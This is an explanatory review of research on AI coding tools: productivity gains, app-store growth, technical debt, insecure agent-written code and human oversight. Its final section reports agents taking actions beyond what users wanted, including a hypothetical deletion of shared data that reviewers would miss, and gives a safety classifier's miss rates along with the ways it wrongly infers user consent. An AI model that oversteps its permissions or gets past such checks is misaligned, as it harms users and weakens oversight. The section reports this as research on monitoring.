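Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on Copilot. They used subscriptions, usage records or traces in public code to date each developer's first use of a tool. For example, Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer who commits one has probably started using Claude Code.

The study then paired each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier. Suppose a developer first gave an autonomous agent a task on 10 September 2025. Her match would be someone who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024, had made a similar number of commits in the previous 11 weeks, and never appeared in the records as a user of these tools. The study compared how much each person's output changed from their own earlier average.

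A developer matched from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would hide part of AI's effect. Using a match from the previous year avoids this and keeps holidays aligned. However, anything else that raised output in 2025 but not in 2024 is then counted as an effect of AI.

New users experiment a lot, and their commits more than tripled in the first week after they adopted agents. The main results therefore cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

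### Gains at each stage

| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

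The study's best-known figures, in the last column, are for all the tools together: 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Interactive agents alone account for 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The 741% increase in lines therefore goes with the 20% increase in releases, not the 30%.

The totals are sums of estimates from different groups of developers. The autocomplete estimates come from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates come from developers who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody followed one group through all three kinds of tool. To separate the two kinds of agent, the researchers credited commits in an agent's own pull requests to autonomous agents and the rest of the gain to interactive ones.

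The total for releases includes nothing for autonomous agents. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, Eastwood explains that these agents cannot release software directly. That is a weak reason to exclude them, because autocomplete can't release software either and is still credited with 10%. Demirer and colleagues also give a better reason. A release belongs to a whole project, so they couldn't tell how much an agent's commits contributed to it. The 20% for interactive agents probably includes some of the autonomous agents' contribution, since many of the developers behind that figure used both kinds of agent.

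All these figures are averages of individual percentages, which give a lot of weight to developers who produce little. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 12%. The gains were largest among the least active developers, so total output grew much less than the averages suggest. In a check based on raw counts, the researchers divided agent users into tenths by their earlier output on each measure. In the top tenth, commits rose by 12% and pull requests by 9%, while releases didn't change.

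### The production model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production in six stages, which are the six rows of the table. Each stage after the first combines the output of the previous stage with effort:

yₛ = [ α yₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − α) eₛ^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- yₛ is the output of stage s, such as pull requests, and yₛ₋₁ is the output of the stage before it, such as commits.
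- eₛ is the effort at stage s, such as reviewing and making design decisions.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the earlier stage's output.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Above 1, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewing.

AI can add to the effort at a stage of development in two ways. It can make each hour of a person's work more productive, as autocomplete does for writing code, or it can produce the output itself and leave a person to review it. In the second case, the usable output is the smaller of what the AI produces and what people have time to review.

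Now suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, while effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output grows by the factor

G = [ θ A^ρ + (1 − θ) ]^(1/ρ)

θ is the output elasticity. When the previous stage produces 1% more, this stage produces about θ% more. Applying the formula again, with G in place of A, gives the gain one stage later.

The researchers fitted θ and σ to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with the first stage. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The low elasticity, σ, means that extra code is of little use without extra human effort.

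### An illustrative example

Take σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, and an output elasticity of 0.5. This second value is lower than the estimate and serves only to keep the arithmetic simple. If AI doubles the output of one stage, the next stage grows by a factor of

[ 0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5 ]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) = 1.21

That is a gain of 21%. Putting 1.21 back into the formula gives 1.09, so the stage after that gains 9%.

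Under full automation, the first of these stages could produce an unlimited amount. When σ is below 1, the gain at the next stage still has a limit:

G = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26

Unlimited output therefore raises the next stage by only 26%, barely more than doubling does.

A tool's effect on releases also depends on where it enters the sequence. Doubling pull requests, which are two stages before releases, raises releases by 9%, while doubling lines of code, which are five stages before, raises them by less than 1%.

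With the estimated output elasticity of 0.75, the limit on the gain at the next stage is higher, at 59%. But even unlimited code would raise releases, five stages later, by about 9%, and the 228% increase in lines from autocomplete already produces almost exactly that gain. If the model is right, faster code writing can barely increase releases further, and more gains have to come from help with the later stages.

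### Comparing the model with the results

The next table compares the measured gains with the gains the formula gives at the estimated values. The calculation for interactive agents assumes they only write code.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Interactive agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
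| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The model fits the autocomplete results well, which is expected because two adjustable numbers were fitted to five results. Agents do much better than the model predicts. Autonomous agents increased pull requests by 72%, while the model predicts about 20% for a tool that only writes code. The difference is probably because agents also help with later stages. An interactive agent can summarise a change for the developer who commits it, and an autonomous agent opens pull requests itself.

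Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and treat the elasticity as suggestive. The model assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage, though reviewing a pull request and preparing a release are quite different jobs. More importantly, the formula holds human effort fixed, but a developer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing. In the illustrative example, unlimited code raises the next stage by 26%, but if she also doubles her effort there, the gain is 152%. The limit is therefore a poor forecast for a team that reorganises its work.

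Wordy code could also explain part of the pattern, because it adds lines without affecting later stages. The researchers reply that wordiness doesn't affect the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and that gains in these also shrink from stage to stage. Developers with AI may be splitting the same work into more commits, too. The average number of lines per commit didn't fall, which is evidence against this, although wordier code could hide some splitting.

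### Docker as a placebo

To check whether the gains came from people adopting tools at the start of busy periods, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro and Docker. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. They detected Docker, like Claude Code, by a file that developers add to their projects.

| Increase in weeks 21–30 | GitHub Pro | Docker | Interactive agents |
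|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 179% | 183% | 741% |
| Commits | 14% (not significant) | 23% | 109% |
| Pull requests | −23% (not significant) | 22% | 65% |
| Releases | 8% (not significant) | 12% | 20% |

Even if Docker's whole effect on commits came from busy periods, subtracting it would still leave an increase of about 86% from interactive agents, which is good evidence that coding really increased. For releases, the same subtraction leaves 8%, with a 95% interval from roughly −3% to 18% if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Part of the increase in releases may therefore have nothing to do with AI. But the subtraction probably removes too much, because Docker is meant to make software easier to ship and some of the people who adopted it in 2025 must also have been using AI.

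Docker also complicates the elasticity estimate. Its gains shrink from 183% for lines to 12% for releases, much as autocomplete's shrink from 228% to 10%, and Docker's are larger for files, pull requests and releases. The same human bottlenecks would slow any burst of coding, so this doesn't refute the model. But a new project often begins with thousands of lines of standard files that need little review, which would produce a similar pattern without any bottleneck. The value of 0.25 is based entirely on the autocomplete results, so it is much less certain than the finding that agents increase coding.

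### What counts as a release

Most developers don't publish a release in a typical week. The study measures growth relative to each person's earlier output, so it had to leave out everyone with no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. This excluded 88% of the agent adoptions in its commit analysis. If an agent helped someone publish their first release, the result doesn't include that release.

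The measure is also coarse. For each week, Demirer and colleagues took the projects a developer had recently worked on and counted those with at least one release, whoever published it. A project that goes from one release a week to ten still counts once. This can matter a lot for software that is released often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counted releases of the harnesses for five coding agents and found that four of them each averaged 10 to 18 a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code.

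The release count can also overstate the gain. If a developer contributes to more projects, more of those projects will publish a release in a given week, even if none publishes more often than before. Interactive agents raised the number of projects people worked on in a week by 26%, which might account for much of the 20% rise in releases.

The pooled 20% also averages over large differences between tools. The figure was 29% for Claude Code, but close to zero for Copilot's interactive agent and for developers who adopted Codex. The study doesn't show whether this is because the tools differ or because more skilled developers chose Claude Code.

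All of this evidence comes from public repositories. Microsoft's records from November 2025 show that only 24% of the people using Copilot's autonomous agent appear in the public data, because the others used it only in private repositories. The data include 73% of the use by those who do appear. The study therefore describes public work fairly well but misses most company software. Many companies update a website or an internal system continuously and never publish a numbered release.

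### When better models arrived

The timing of changes in the gains from Claude Code suggests that better models increased them. Demirer and colleagues tracked developers who adopted it within three weeks of its launch. These developers' gain in commits declined and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Developers who adopted autocomplete in mid-2022 showed no such growth, and the model behind it didn't change during the period studied.

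The researchers conclude that the gains grew more because of better models than because of practice. He et al. couldn't separate these two effects at the company they studied. The researchers' evidence is clearer because everyone in the group had used the tool for about the same time. But it rests mainly on one jump among early enthusiasts, and Anthropic was improving the harness as well as the model. The comparison with autocomplete is only partly helpful, because accepting a suggestion takes much less learning than directing an agent.

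The data on releases stop in early February 2026 and miss every model released since, so the figures are already dated if better models drive the gains. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between gains in coding and gains in releases to narrow as agents take over later stages of development. Early signs of this include the jump in pull requests from autonomous agents and the shift to automated review at He and colleagues' company.

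Companies can also move people to the stages that hold up the work. Demirer told Eastwood that companies could make teams smaller, retrain or hire people for merging, releasing and maintenance, and use AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals. He said AI is less able to clear bottlenecks that depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

### More apps, but no more early use

The app stores show whether new software finds users. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces, leaving out apps from large platform owners such as Apple and Google:

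| Marketplace | New products per month |
|---|---|
| Apple App Store | From 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) to about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | From 42,000 (January 2025) to about 60,000 (mid-2026), after years of decline |
| Chrome Web Store (extensions) | From about 5,000 (2023) to about 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| SourceForge (desktop software) | No acceleration |

For the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, the researchers added up the use that each month's new products got in their first three months. They measured use by ratings on Apple's store, because Apple doesn't publish download counts, and by downloads on the other two. Total early use stayed about the same on Apple's and Google's stores and fell on Chrome's, where it had already been falling before agents arrived.

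The share of new products with almost no users also grew. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. On the Chrome Web Store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

There are two main explanations. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish apps without properly testing or polishing them. Or they may be just as good but hard to find, because people have limited time and search rankings favour established apps. Demirer and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. An experiment could, for example by prominently featuring randomly chosen new apps in the store and seeing whether people keep them.

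The researchers also argue that the new apps have done little to help consumers by giving them better choices, since so many fail to find even a modest audience. This is less certain. If a store goes from 40,000 new apps a month to 80,000 while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number with an audience still rises from 8,400 to 11,200. People could switch to these apps and be happier with them without any increase in total use.

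The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks using AI tools to build a news reader called InfoDrizzle, which has had 1,300 downloads and made about $500 in profit. Few users rate the apps they download, so an app like this could easily miss the ten-rating threshold.

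### App data from 2026

Figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower show that the boom in new apps has continued. Tilley reports in *The Vibe Coding Effect?* that Apple's store gained 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* puts the total for the year at almost 560,000 by the end of June, close to the roughly 600,000 for all of 2025.

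Some of this growth makes up for an earlier decline. Tilley notes that the yearly number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, so even after growing by 30% in 2025, it was about a third below its 2016 level. If the pace of early 2026 continued, the yearly number would pass its 2016 level by the end of 2026.

Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that the number of new apps doubled in the first half of the year while downloads rose by 2%. These figures come from a different data provider and a later period than Demirer and colleagues' result. They agree with that result but can't explain it any better.

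### Software built for one customer

A tool that a company builds for its own staff may never appear in an app store or as a public release. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looked for signs that organisations are building software they would once have bought. It found that the number of new public repositories rose 67% in a year, but it doesn't show that agents caused the increase.

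In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents from 97 countries in May and June 2026, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. If those answers are accurate, some of the gain from agents is going into software that app-store data don't count. But the survey doesn't show how much money these organisations saved or whether the replacements worked well. Spending data show no general move away from bought software so far, and its share of US investment has grown.

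Malo and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which researchers would choose a task and decide what counts as an acceptable tool before an agent builds it. The researchers would then record the full cost of building, checking, running and maintaining the tool, and compare it with the price of buying one. A few dozen such comparisons would be better evidence about the value of this hidden software than another count of repositories.

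## Is the added code harder to maintain or less secure?

Code that works today can still be hard to change next year. Software engineers call the extra work this causes technical debt. For example, a developer who copies a tax calculation into five files instead of writing one shared function saves a few minutes, but whoever updates the tax rate later has to find all five copies.

Open-source projects that adopt AI tools accumulate more of the usual signs of technical debt, though part of the increase may come from having more code. In the first randomised trial to give AI-assisted code to developers who hadn't written it, the developers had no clear extra trouble working with it. The evidence on security is more worrying than the evidence on maintenance.

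### What the measures can show

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds by reading code without running it | Which warnings are false alarms or only concern style |
| Cognitive complexity | Branches, loops and other breaks in the flow of the code, with extra points for nesting | Whether people really find the code hard to change |
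| Churn | Lines that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding them | Whether they were fixing a mistake or improving a draft |
| Reverts | Changes that developers undo | Faults that nobody has noticed, or that a later change fixes |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that an attacker could exploit | Flaws that the tests don't look for |

Cognitive complexity gives one point to a simple "if" and two points to an "if" inside another, because the reader has to keep both conditions in mind. Researchers often add up the points, or the warnings, for a whole codebase, and both totals rise as a project grows, even if the code gets no worse. Revert rates can understate problems, so the flat revert rate at the company that doubled its pull requests is only weak evidence that quality held up.

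The best way to test for vulnerabilities is to attack the running program. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, but a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor with similar projects that had no such file. Most of the 806 added the file between August 2024 and March 2025. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors.

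The gain in speed was large but short. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and developers initially added several times as many lines as usual. After two months, neither measure was significantly higher than it would have been without Cursor. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, averaging 30% and 42% respectively.

Much of the increase may come from the codebase getting larger. In a second model, which followed how size, speed and quality affected each other over time, Cursor had no effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9% with codebase size held constant. The two models' results are somewhat hard to reconcile, because the first model also adjusted for lines of code.

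The result also depends on the statistical method. Two of the three methods that He and colleagues tried showed significant increases in warnings and complexity. The third, the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, gave small decreases that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that each month's group of adopters included too few projects for this method to detect an effect, but they advise caution about the findings on quality.

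New warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, while security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 and warnings about faulty logic from 7.6 to 9.7. Warnings about outdated or misused functions became rarer. This comparison has no control group, but it suggests that most of the extra warnings concern tidiness rather than bugs.

Technical debt alone probably didn't erase the gain in speed. Higher complexity predicted slower work later, but the researchers estimate that it would have had to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers lost enthusiasm and stopped using the tool. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, although those may have been busy months anyway.

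### Projects that adopted autonomous agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used nearly the same method to study agents that submit their own pull requests. It separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use from 167 that had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. Most of the projects received their first pull request from an agent between April and June 2025.

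| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +4% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | +1% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | +17% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +35% |

Six months after adopting an agent as their first AI tool, projects were still adding at least 49% more lines of code a month than expected. In projects that had already used other AI tools, commits rose briefly by about a quarter, but by the sixth month the estimated effects were negative.

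AI editors may have already delivered most of the available gain. But the projects with AI editors were also larger and busier, with a median of 693 pull requests compared with 122, so their maintainers may have been slower to accept an agent's work whatever tools they had used before.

The 35% rise in complexity is more convincing for the first group than for projects that already had AI editors. In those projects, complexity was already significantly higher than in the comparison group two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something else, perhaps the editors themselves, must have caused part of the increase.

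### When another developer takes over the code

Warnings and complexity scores are only indirect signs of trouble. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured the trouble itself by making one group of developers extend another group's code:

1. In late 2024, volunteers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. About half used AI assistants, mainly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor.
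2. The researchers randomly assigned 75 new developers to one of the finished versions, without saying who had written it or how.
3. The new developers added a second feature without using AI.

| Result for the second developer | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

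None of these differences is statistically significant. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the quality score, but the time measurements don't depend on that tool.

The trial could have missed a moderate slowdown. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and Borg and colleagues calculate that they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% in the other group, which is a small warning sign.

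### Why these results can all be true

Suppose a project has 10,000 lines of code and 200 warnings, and with AI it grows to 13,000 lines and 260 warnings. The number of warnings has risen by 30%, but there are still 20 per 1,000 lines, so a developer changing one feature may notice no difference. Someone moving the whole project to a new version of its programming language has 30% more code to get through. The trial measured the first kind of work, and the totals in the open-source studies come closer to measuring the second.

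The 9% estimate for Cursor suggests that AI-assisted code is slightly more complex for its size. If so, a trial with 75 people would probably not detect the effect of that extra complexity on working time.

The people and tools differed too. The trial's participants were mostly experienced professionals who knew that others would assess their work, and few of them let an AI tool do most of the coding. An open-source maintainer who merges an agent's pull request may read it less carefully. Technical debt also had little time to build up in the trial, which had only one follow-up task, while the open-source studies cover months of changes that build on earlier ones.

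The trial is therefore good evidence that using AI doesn't inevitably produce code that other people struggle with, but it provides little evidence about projects where agents write most of the code and nobody cleans it up.

### How often agents write insecure code

Agents often write working code that an attacker can exploit. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 150 vulnerabilities from real software. For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and told an agent what the missing part should do, without mentioning security. The agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file, or a large part of the project, making three tasks per vulnerability and 450 in total. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

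The six models produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 24.7%.

In one task, agents had to rebuild a service that imports files uploaded by users. Kimi K3 read the relevant code and expanded its own checks from 27 to 33 after finding a bug. Its version passed all 14 functional tests, but it read the uploads with a function that lets a file create arbitrary objects inside the program, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same function.

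The models avoided some kinds of flaw much more often than others:

| Kind of flaw | Attempts that worked and avoided it |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 34% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 24% |
| Injection, where the program runs a user's input as a command | 24% |
| Missing checks on who may do what | 18% |
| Requests to network addresses the server shouldn't contact | 2% |
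| Disclosure of private information | 1% |

A careful programmer checks the length of a list without being asked, but avoiding the flaws at the bottom of the table requires a decision not specified in the request, such as which data to withhold. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may encourage them to neglect such decisions, but they didn't compare training methods.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by only about one point. Even with this request, most tasks ended with code that was broken or insecure.

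Every task in this benchmark comes from a place where the original code was vulnerable, so that code would have scored zero, and the selection of public vulnerabilities favoured difficult cases. These percentages therefore don't describe ordinary programming. Agents often write vulnerable code where people did too, but the benchmark doesn't measure which of the two writes safer code overall.

### Whether newer models are safer

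*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three generations from each. Every model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 short tasks. For all seven developers, the newest generation wrote working and secure code more often than the oldest.

Progress was uneven, however. No developer closed the gap between the two scores, because some working code still failed the security tests. With one attempt per task, Google's gap didn't shrink significantly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro improved almost as much at writing working code as at writing secure code. Some of the newest models from Google and OpenAI also made memory and arithmetic errors that their predecessors had avoided. The study tested models on single functions, without an agent's tools, and included no Claude models.

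Results for agents are harder to compare over time because each benchmark uses different tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote. Wu and colleagues also found such flaws in around 70% of Claude Fable 5's working code, but on tasks chosen partly for their difficulty.

Agents that test their own work can still write insecure code. *DualGauge* (2025) examined failed attempts and found that the code often contained an incomplete defence. The agents' own tests were too weak to expose the vulnerability, so nothing prompted the agents to revise the code again.

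### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents look at nearby code to match a project's conventions, and they can copy that code's flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed code from 20 places where a memory error was possible, all in real C and C++ projects. Agents filled each gap twice, and the only difference was whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check.

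GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. Across the five models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell by an average of 35 percentage points. The effect was much smaller in another test, where agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications present, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4.

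Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the problem in the C and C++ projects but didn't remove it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, they identified the flaw in 70% of cases, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the problem.

Technical debt can compound when agents copy flaws from existing code, because each copy becomes another bad example for the next agent. Repairs also become more valuable, since a secure example can improve the code that agents write later.

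### Costs that nobody has measured yet

Some of the debt remains in the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced problems in 302,600 commits that AI tools had labeled as AI-written. Of the problems that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. Most of the problems found (89.3%) were code smells, which are signs of awkward design rather than bugs. The rest could be more serious. In one project, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the resulting error remained for three weeks.

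The 22.7% figure doesn't show whether people's mistakes last as long. It also combines old commits with recent ones, whose problems developers have had little time to fix, and a problem counts as gone even if someone only deleted the code around it.

The two open-source studies report effects for only about six months after adoption. Nobody has yet followed a large, mostly agent-written codebase for five or ten years, through changes of staff and major upgrades. Researchers haven't shown whether the extra vulnerabilities lead to more break-ins, or how quickly copied flaws build up over hundreds of changes.

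Better agents could make some of this technical debt easier to fix. Complexity scores reflect what people find hard to read, and they may matter less if agents do most of the maintenance. To find out, companies would have to record which code was written by agents and compare its maintenance hours, computing costs and failures over several years with those of similar code written by people.

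## How well do people check the work of coding agents?

Developers have three chances to catch an agent's mistake. They can approve or refuse its actions while it works, review the finished change before merging it, and watch the software after release. Suppose an agent fixing the kernS bug deletes a shared folder of old test data to free up space. A developer who approves each command can stop the deletion. A colleague who reviews the pull request will see the repaired function but not the deletion, because the folder was never part of the repository. After release, nobody will notice the loss until someone needs the data.

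| Point of control | What a person can see | What a person can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | The next command or edit, and the conversation so far | How the action fits into a change that isn't finished |
| Reviewing the change | Every edited line, the agent's description and the test results | Commands that left no trace in the code, and work the agent skipped |
| Watching the release | Crashes, error logs and complaints | Faults that nobody has triggered or noticed |

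### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the program by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from checking every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because a user who is asked to approve each command can refuse it without interrupting. But some of the difference may be a selection effect, since people who reach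 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it.

Many interruptions are not responses to mistakes. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. However, the median turn lasts 45 seconds, so there is often little to correct.

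People supervise complex work less closely than simple work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come from more experienced users.

Later figures suggest that approval prompts are a poor way to get people's attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command or make an edit, but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a plan is easier to judge, because users can compare it with what they wanted. To judge a command that deletes a file, they may need to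 know what else depends on that file.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people pay attention to approval prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

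The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. People may be more careful with a company's live database, so 13.6% is probably an underestimate for such work. The decline over the session is more worrying, because ordinary users also see long runs of harmless prompts.

### Letting a classifier approve

Claude Code's auto mode hands most of these decisions to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles an action:

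1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can undo with version control.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a quick check that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
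4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

The closer look reduces needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
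| Quick check and closer look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have stopped about 850, and the full process stopped about 40. The second stage can add misses but can't correct any, because it examines only the actions that the quick check flags. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

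In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a branch.

Whether auto mode makes work safer depends on what it replaces. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six dangerous commands that it allowed. But Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt. Such users may be rare. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

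Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

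### Who reviews agents' pull requests?

AIDev is a public collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests, with labels for those that agents wrote. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used it to study who reviews agents' pull requests, and found that 61% had no recorded review.

That sounds like neglect, but it mostly reflects which projects are in the sample. The researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. Their counts give these shares:

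| Pull requests | Number | No review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all projects studied | 33,596 | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| By agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| By people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 35% | 35% | 31% |

Within the same projects, agents' work was slightly more likely than people's to get a review, and almost equally likely to get a human reviewer. In the remaining projects, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no review. Many of these may be small projects run by one person. Even without a review, the developer may have watched the agent work or read the code before merging it.

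In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Leaving out these and other automated commands, reviewed pull requests by agents had about 0.6 human comments each, and those by people had 1.1. The difference in scrutiny may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the remaining comments, such as "done" and "thanks", were probably authors' replies, and an agent's pull request often has no human author to reply.

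The share of pull requests without review also depends on how review is defined. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used AIDev too, but kept only closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub bookmarks). It counted a pull request as human-reviewed if a person had commented on it, and 89% met that standard.

In the projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% in 2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. The share of projects that merged every agent pull request unreviewed fell from 34% to 13%. But more reviews don't necessarily mean more human attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviews became more common while human reviews became rarer.

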